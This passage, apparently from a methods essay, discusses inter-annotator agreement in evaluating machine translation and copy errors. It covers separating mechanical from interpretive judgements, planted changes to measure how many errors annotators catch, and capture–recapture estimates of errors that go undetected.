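They conclude that scores for single sentences make no sense, whether a person or a program produces them. They add that agreement improves with training and larger samples. They make an exception for "very trivial mechanical spelling errors", which they think people can measure accurately even in small samples.

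The strongest support for this view is that professional translators who regularly used MQM still disagreed in the re-annotation study, with character F1 below 0.4 even after they had rechecked the annotations. Better instructions can't settle whether an awkward but correct phrase counts as an error, because fluent readers differ about it.

But ambiguity can't explain all of the disagreement, because people marked 30 or 41 percent more errors when they went back over their own annotations of the same text. One person may also read a sentence differently on different days, though, and this must account for some of the additions.

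That reply is less convincing for errors that people had already recognized. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that appeared in both of two translations of the same source. Annotators who saw one translation at a time highlighted the same words in both only 27 percent of the time in Chinese–English and 45 percent in English–German. When they saw the two translations side by side, this rose to 68 and 79 percent. The language was equally ambiguous in both conditions, so much of the inconsistency came from how the researchers presented the task.

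Agreement between annotators rose less. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on which translation they rated better, went from 0.22 to 0.25 in Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 in English–German. A better layout therefore seems to improve annotators' self-consistency more than their agreement with each other, roughly as expected if they sometimes overlook errors and also interpret them differently.

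#### The exception for spelling

The exception matters for copying because most copying errors are more like misspellings than mistranslations. An annotator can see that "50" isn't "5" without knowing what the author meant.

The data on spelling are limited. Kappa for spelling was 0.00 in the Croatian study, which seems to contradict the exception. But the annotators marked only 16 words as misspelled between them, and one annotator may have marked none, which would make kappa exactly zero. In the 2014 study by Lommel and colleagues, annotators disagreed about whether a sentence had a spelling error in only about 1 to 2 percent of cases, compared with 23 to 27 percent for mistranslation. These low rates are weak evidence of agreement, because a rare type of error has a low disagreement rate even if annotators never agree about it.

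Neither result refutes the exception, because a tired reader can overlook a spelling error even when the correct answer is clear. A judgement is *mechanical* if a fixed rule gives the same answer no matter who applies it. People can still misapply the rule, and a program is the better choice for the simplest comparisons.

### Mechanical and interpretive judgements in copying

The argument from ambiguity therefore applies to only some of the decisions involved in checking a copy:

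| Question about a change | Mechanical? | Where interpretation comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output differ from the source? | Yes, if the source is reliable digital text | Blurred letters on a scanned page |
| Which words are missing, extra or altered? | Yes, once the rules fix the unit and the alignment | How to divide up a rewritten paragraph |
| Does the change affect a number or a negation? | Mostly | "No" is a negation, but "No. 5" is a number |
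| Did the specification allow it? | Only where a written rule covers the case | "A clean copy of this leaflet" |
| Did it correct a fault in the source? | Rarely | "Denturist" to "dentist" |
| How severe is it? | No | The added advice about water |

Much of the disagreement in the 2014 study was about which words to highlight, which software can determine for a copy. Most disputes over error types also disappear, because annotators of a copy don't have to choose between mistranslation and terminology. The remaining disagreements are mainly about whether a change was authorized and how severe it is.

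Evaluators can reduce the judgment needed to decide whether a change was authorized by writing more rules, as Distributed Proofreaders does for quotation marks. But no list of rules can cover every case. A rule to remove running headers, for example, may leave it unclear what to do with a chapter title that appears only in the header.

Annotators can also agree on the wrong answer when they follow a mechanical rule. HalOmi grades the severity of an omission by the number of missing words, with one or two words at the mildest level and three or more rated as worse. Annotators who follow this rule will nearly always agree, but they will put the leaflet's missing "not" at the mildest level. For severity, some disagreement among annotators who consider the patient is better than perfect agreement on a word count.

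### Designs for checking copies

Evaluators should have software find the differences between source and output, and have people judge them. In *Machine translation errors and the translation process*, Carl and Toledo Báez (2019) split the annotation of translations into two similar steps. Annotators matched pieces of the source with pieces of the output, then labelled the errors, and the researchers measured agreement on each step. When the source of a copy task is digital, a program can do the matching, so only the labels need an agreement statistic.

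Suppose the software lists 60 differences and two people decide whether the specification allowed each one. They both reject 30, both accept 22 and disagree about eight. The 400-sentence example also had eight disagreements, but kappa is now 0.73 instead of 0.19. The unchanged sentences are gone, and the annotators no longer have to notice the changes. Because the task is different, the higher figure doesn't mean these annotators are more careful. Evaluators should publish the counts as well as the kappa, so that readers can see what the figure covers.

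The two annotators should grade the list without seeing each other's answers, and then discuss the changes they disagreed about. Agreement should be calculated from the answers they gave before the discussion. In the Croatian study, the annotators occasionally talked about difficult sentences while they worked, which may have raised the study's kappas.

Annotators should also see identical changes together. If a model writes "Portuguese" for "Portapique" five times, a person who sees the cases an hour apart may grade them differently. The side-by-side results of Song and colleagues suggest that grouping the cases would reduce this inconsistency. One of the changes may still need a different grade because of its context.

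#### Training and planted changes

Annotators can first practise on copies with known errors. The appendix to *Experts, Errors, and Context* lists MQM's advice to researchers, including a test set of known errors, three annotators per text and sessions of about half an hour. Short sessions matter for copies too, because annotators can easily stop paying attention when they review a long list of harmless changes.

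Planted changes measure how often an annotator catches serious errors. An evaluator could add 20 altered doses and dropped negations to a list of 300 differences, mostly in punctuation. If an annotator grades 18 of the 20 as serious, the estimated catch rate is 90 percent, though with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. The planted changes should resemble the model's real errors, and the evaluator must remove them before scoring the model. The evaluator should also report each annotator's rate separately, because an average would have hidden one English–German translator who accepted 79 percent of the false marks.

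If a model judge proposes severities, some of its proposals should be deliberately wrong, because an annotator who approves those is probably not reading the changes. In the re-annotation study, starting from automatic annotations saved 12 percent of the annotation time in Chinese–English and 2 percent in English–German, and it usually brought translators' marks closer to the rechecked ones. But the annotators in that study were experienced professionals. For numbers, names and negations, it is safer to hide the judge's proposed severity until the annotator has chosen one.

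#### Second passes over scanned pages

When the only source is a scanned page, people may have to find the differences themselves, and a second pass, preferably by someone else, becomes much more valuable. In the re-annotation study, translators marked 55 to 59 percent more errors when they reviewed a colleague's annotations, compared with 30 to 41 percent more when they reviewed their own. They also deleted about twice as large a share of a colleague's marks as of their own, so someone has to check the deletions against the page.

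If two people read the page independently, the overlap in the errors they find gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. The estimated total is the number of errors one reader found times the number the other found, divided by the number both found. In the 400-sentence example, that is 5 × 5 ÷ 1, or 25 sentences with errors. The readers found nine between them, so about 16 would remain undetected.

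The estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is so small. If the readers had marked two of the same sentences, it would fall from 25 to about 12. It also assumes that every marked sentence contains an error and that all errors are equally easy to find. Both readers will tend to notice garbled words and miss a plausible wrong name, which makes the estimate too low. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the 98 percent agreement might have stopped after two readings, whereas an estimate of 16 missed sentences is a good reason to ask for a third.
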